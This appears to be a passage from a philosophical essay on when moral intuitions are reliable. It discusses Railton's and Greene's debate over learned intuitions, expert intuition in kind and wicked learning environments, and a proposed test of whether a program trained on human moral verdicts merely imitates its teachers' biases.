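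Consistency doesn't guarantee much reliability. A program that answers "no" to everything never contradicts itself, and a bigot may apply the same prejudice to every case.

People also have to agree that the descriptions are equivalent. Nobody thinks it matters whether the options are labeled with numbers or letters. But the two versions of the injured deer dilemma are equivalent only if it makes no moral difference whether someone intervenes or stands by, and many people think it does.

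The same difficulty arises in deciding which features are irrelevant. Raia (2025), in *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making*, describes Greene's argument that people reject pushing the stranger because they react to physical violence at close quarters, which has no moral importance in itself. Raia replies that intuitions respond to the whole story rather than to one simple feature.

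Railton's classroom polls give Raia some support. In one case, a suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus, and the only way to save five passengers is to push a large man into the bomber, which will kill both. Of 42 students, 70% said one should push. Most students objected to beckoning a man onto the track, which takes no force, so force alone does not explain which acts they reject.

Railton acknowledges that the bus case differs from the footbridge case in far too many ways for a clean comparison. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) suggests that the push may still provoke an aversion that the terrorist attack makes easy to override. The polls recorded only people's answers, so they can't show whether Greene is right.

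### Survival of reflection

A verdict that people keep after thinking it over seems more trustworthy than one they give up. Railton asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians. If swerving would kill one pedestrian at the side of the road, 82% said yes. If it would kill the car's passenger, only 38% did. He then asked whose point of view they had taken, and about two thirds had imagined themselves in the car. When he asked again about the passenger, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did.

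The students' first answers apparently depended on where they had imagined themselves, a factor an impartial judge would ignore. Reflection seems to have removed this error, though some students may have guessed the point their teacher was making.

The footbridge verdict changed too. In one class, 41% were willing to push the man when Railton first asked, and by the end of a term of ethics 56% of a class were. Railton does not conclude that the new majority is right. The students may have corrected a mistake, or clever arguments may have swayed them.

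Reflection also has to work with the intuitions a person already has. Many philosophers revise their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other until the two agree. Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. Greene objects that if the original judgements are faulty, this process may only make them more consistent. He thinks people should also consider how they came by each intuition.

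### Railton and Greene on learned intuitions

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that intuitions often deserve more credit than psychologists give them. On his view, the affective system learns from experience and keeps updating its evaluation of a person's options, rather than producing fixed reactions to simple triggers.

His main example, as Greene retells it, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is strong, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of dealing with people, and it led her to act against her habits.

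In his 2017 paper, Railton adds evidence that learning can go beyond past experience. When rats rest after exploring a maze, the brain regions that map it show activity patterns for routes they have never taken, including shortcuts. If people do something similar with social situations, that would support his view of intuition as a quick simulation. Finding a route through a maze is very different from making a moral judgment, but the finding counts against the idea that quick evaluations can only repeat old habits.

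Greene accepts that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, but replies that even the best learning goes wrong unless it meets two conditions. First, the training cases must be representative of the cases a person will later judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be able to fish in the Mediterranean but not through the ice in Manitoba. Second, the feedback must reward what the person actually values. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. Every meal is rewarding, so more experience strengthens the rat's habit of eating the food that is poisoning it.

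He thinks the footbridge case fails the first condition. A person's horror may accurately reflect what violence usually does and still be a poor guide to a case where, by stipulation, violence produces the best outcome.

Public controversies often fail the second condition. People reward members of their own group for sharing its views on abortion or climate change, so a quick social learner may just pick up the group's biases faster. Greene illustrates this by adding a prosecutor to Railton's story who is even better attuned to the jury than the defence lawyer. The prosecutor subtly plays on the jurors' racial fears, and they convict an innocent man. Both lawyers have reliable intuitions about what persuades a jury, but that doesn't make their intuitions about justice reliable.

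Railton can accept all of this. Greene quotes a 2014 passage in which Railton says that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic" and depend on the experience behind them. Railton's later paper explains much prejudice as accurate learning from a skewed sample. Children pick up their society's hierarchy, and those in stigmatised groups often absorb the negative stereotypes about themselves. Greene describes the dispute as one of emphasis, and both philosophers want people to find out how their intuitions arise before deciding when to trust them. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* is stricter, arguing that philosophers may not appeal to their intuitions without giving reasons to think them trustworthy, however sophisticated the learning that produced them.

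Railton and Greene still differ over the footbridge case. Railton thinks the intuition against pushing may respond to something real, the kind of person who would push. In his class, 78% would trust a roommate less for pushing, although only 59% had said that one should not push. If the same students answered both questions, some of them distrusted the roommate for doing what they thought he should do, so their distrust can't have come simply from thinking he had acted wrongly. Railton also cites studies in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy.

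This is a good defence of the intuition as a judgement of character, but it doesn't settle whether pushing is right in this case. Railton grants that the pusher's character need not be a decisive reason to let five people die, so Greene's doubt about the verdict remains.

Elsewhere, Greene overstates his case by writing that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. That is true of two people who give opposite answers, but not of a population. If 90% say yes and 10% say no, as few as 10% may be wrong.

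Greene also has to answer Kauppinen's objection that the utilitarian premise itself looks like an intuition. He replies that the premise attaches value to a goal rather than a kind of action, so unusual circumstances can't separate the goal from what made it valuable. This protects the premise against unrepresentative cases but not against bad feedback, because a person can also learn to pursue the wrong goal. Greene notes that the poisoned food would fool even a rat that plans ahead.

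### When experience makes intuition accurate

Research on experts supports much the same two conditions. Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition can be skilled when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying mistaken intuitions, while Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

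Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if the experience people learn from closely matches the cases they later judge, and "wicked" if it does not. They describe a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. His predictions were always right because his hands were spreading the disease. A suspicious teacher could make a similar mistake about a pupil. If she treats him as a liar, he may start to hide things from her, and each discovery will confirm her first impression.

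Everyday moral life is a kind learning environment in some respects. A child who hits someone or breaks a promise usually sees the result quickly, and the results are fairly regular. This fits Greene's view that moral intuitions work reasonably well for getting along within a group. But Kauppinen's objection about nurses applies here too, because the other child's tears show that the blow hurt but don't show whether it was justified.

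Many important decisions provide little feedback. Few people decide more than once whether to withdraw a parent's life support or report a colleague for fraud, and they never see what the other choice would have led to. Feedback also comes mostly from those able to complain. A man who insults a friend will probably hear about it, but he is unlikely to hear from the people abroad who were forced to make his shirt. Someone who learns moral intuitions this way is likely to neglect distant people, animals and future generations.

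A strong sense of certainty doesn't make an intuition reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Someone whose moral verdicts come without a strong feeling therefore hasn't lost a dependable way of checking them.

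### Bodily markers under the same conditions

Bodily markers need representative cases and suitable feedback as much as any substitute does, because they are also learned. Greene links the learned feelings he criticises to Damasio's work. If a person's experience was unusual or the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, their stomach will tighten at the wrong acts.

Markers can also prevent their own correction. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad result and so never learn whether that result was typical. Suppose a junior doctor points out a surgeon's mistake and the surgeon humiliates her. Her stomach now tightens whenever she thinks of speaking up, so she stays silent and never discovers that most surgeons would thank her. A cached action value could keep her silent in the same way. A program that learns from many people's experience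 has a better chance of learning how surgeons usually respond, provided some of those people spoke up.

The strongest case for an advantage from bodily feeling is the response to other people's pain. Railton reports that a distress-like reaction begins within 60 to 400 milliseconds of seeing someone hurt, and that responses associated with taking the other person's perspective soon follow. This reaction could alert a witness to a harm that no rule or text mentions. But it doesn't reliably lead the witness to help, because people who tend to feel distress more than concern are more likely to withdraw when helping would require a sacrifice.

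People can retrain a biased response. According to Railton, the most effective way to reduce implicit bias is for members of different groups to work together towards a common goal, which changes the experience they learn from. This can work even in people who still express prejudice. Developers can change a program's training cases more directly, which can make its responses better or worse.

A substitute for bodily markers that gets 15% of a set of cases wrong may still do better than ordinary people, who have the markers but might get 20% wrong. The kind of error also matters, since a program that made fewer mistakes than people could still be the worse judge if it occasionally approved of a murder.

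### A test for imitation

A reliable substitute has to judge better than its teachers in cases where they were misled, whereas an imitation repeats their mistakes along with their other verdicts. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the two should give different answers.

For example, researchers could train a program on verdicts that blame people with a certain accent more harshly for the same acts. They would also give it plenty of information about how the acts affected the victims and what the agents intended. They would then test it on new cases, changing only the accent. If the program became harsher, it would be imitating the verdicts and would not be a reliable substitute. Next they would keep the accent the same and change something that does matter, such as whether a woman knew she was putting poison in her colleague's coffee, because a program that ignored every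 detail of a case would pass the first test.

Harder cases need a better standard than a quick majority vote. A panel of people from several moral traditions could examine the community's 100 verdicts at length, check the facts, and mark as mistakes only the ones they all came to reject. Suppose they marked 20. If the learner disagreed with the community on five questions and at least four of those were among the 20, chance would be a poor explanation, because random disagreements would produce that result less than 1% of the time. The panel could still share a blind spot, so the result would show only that the learner is reliable by the panel's standard.

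The footbridge case would not be among the 20, because people who know all the facts still disagree about it. Researchers can check only whether a verdict on it changes with the wording or with the point of view someone happens to imagine.

Patients with pure autonomic failure and people with ordinary bodily responses should take the same test under the same time limit. If the patients correctly disagreed with the community as often as the other group did, their verdicts on those cases would be as reliable as other people's, even without a bodily response at the time.
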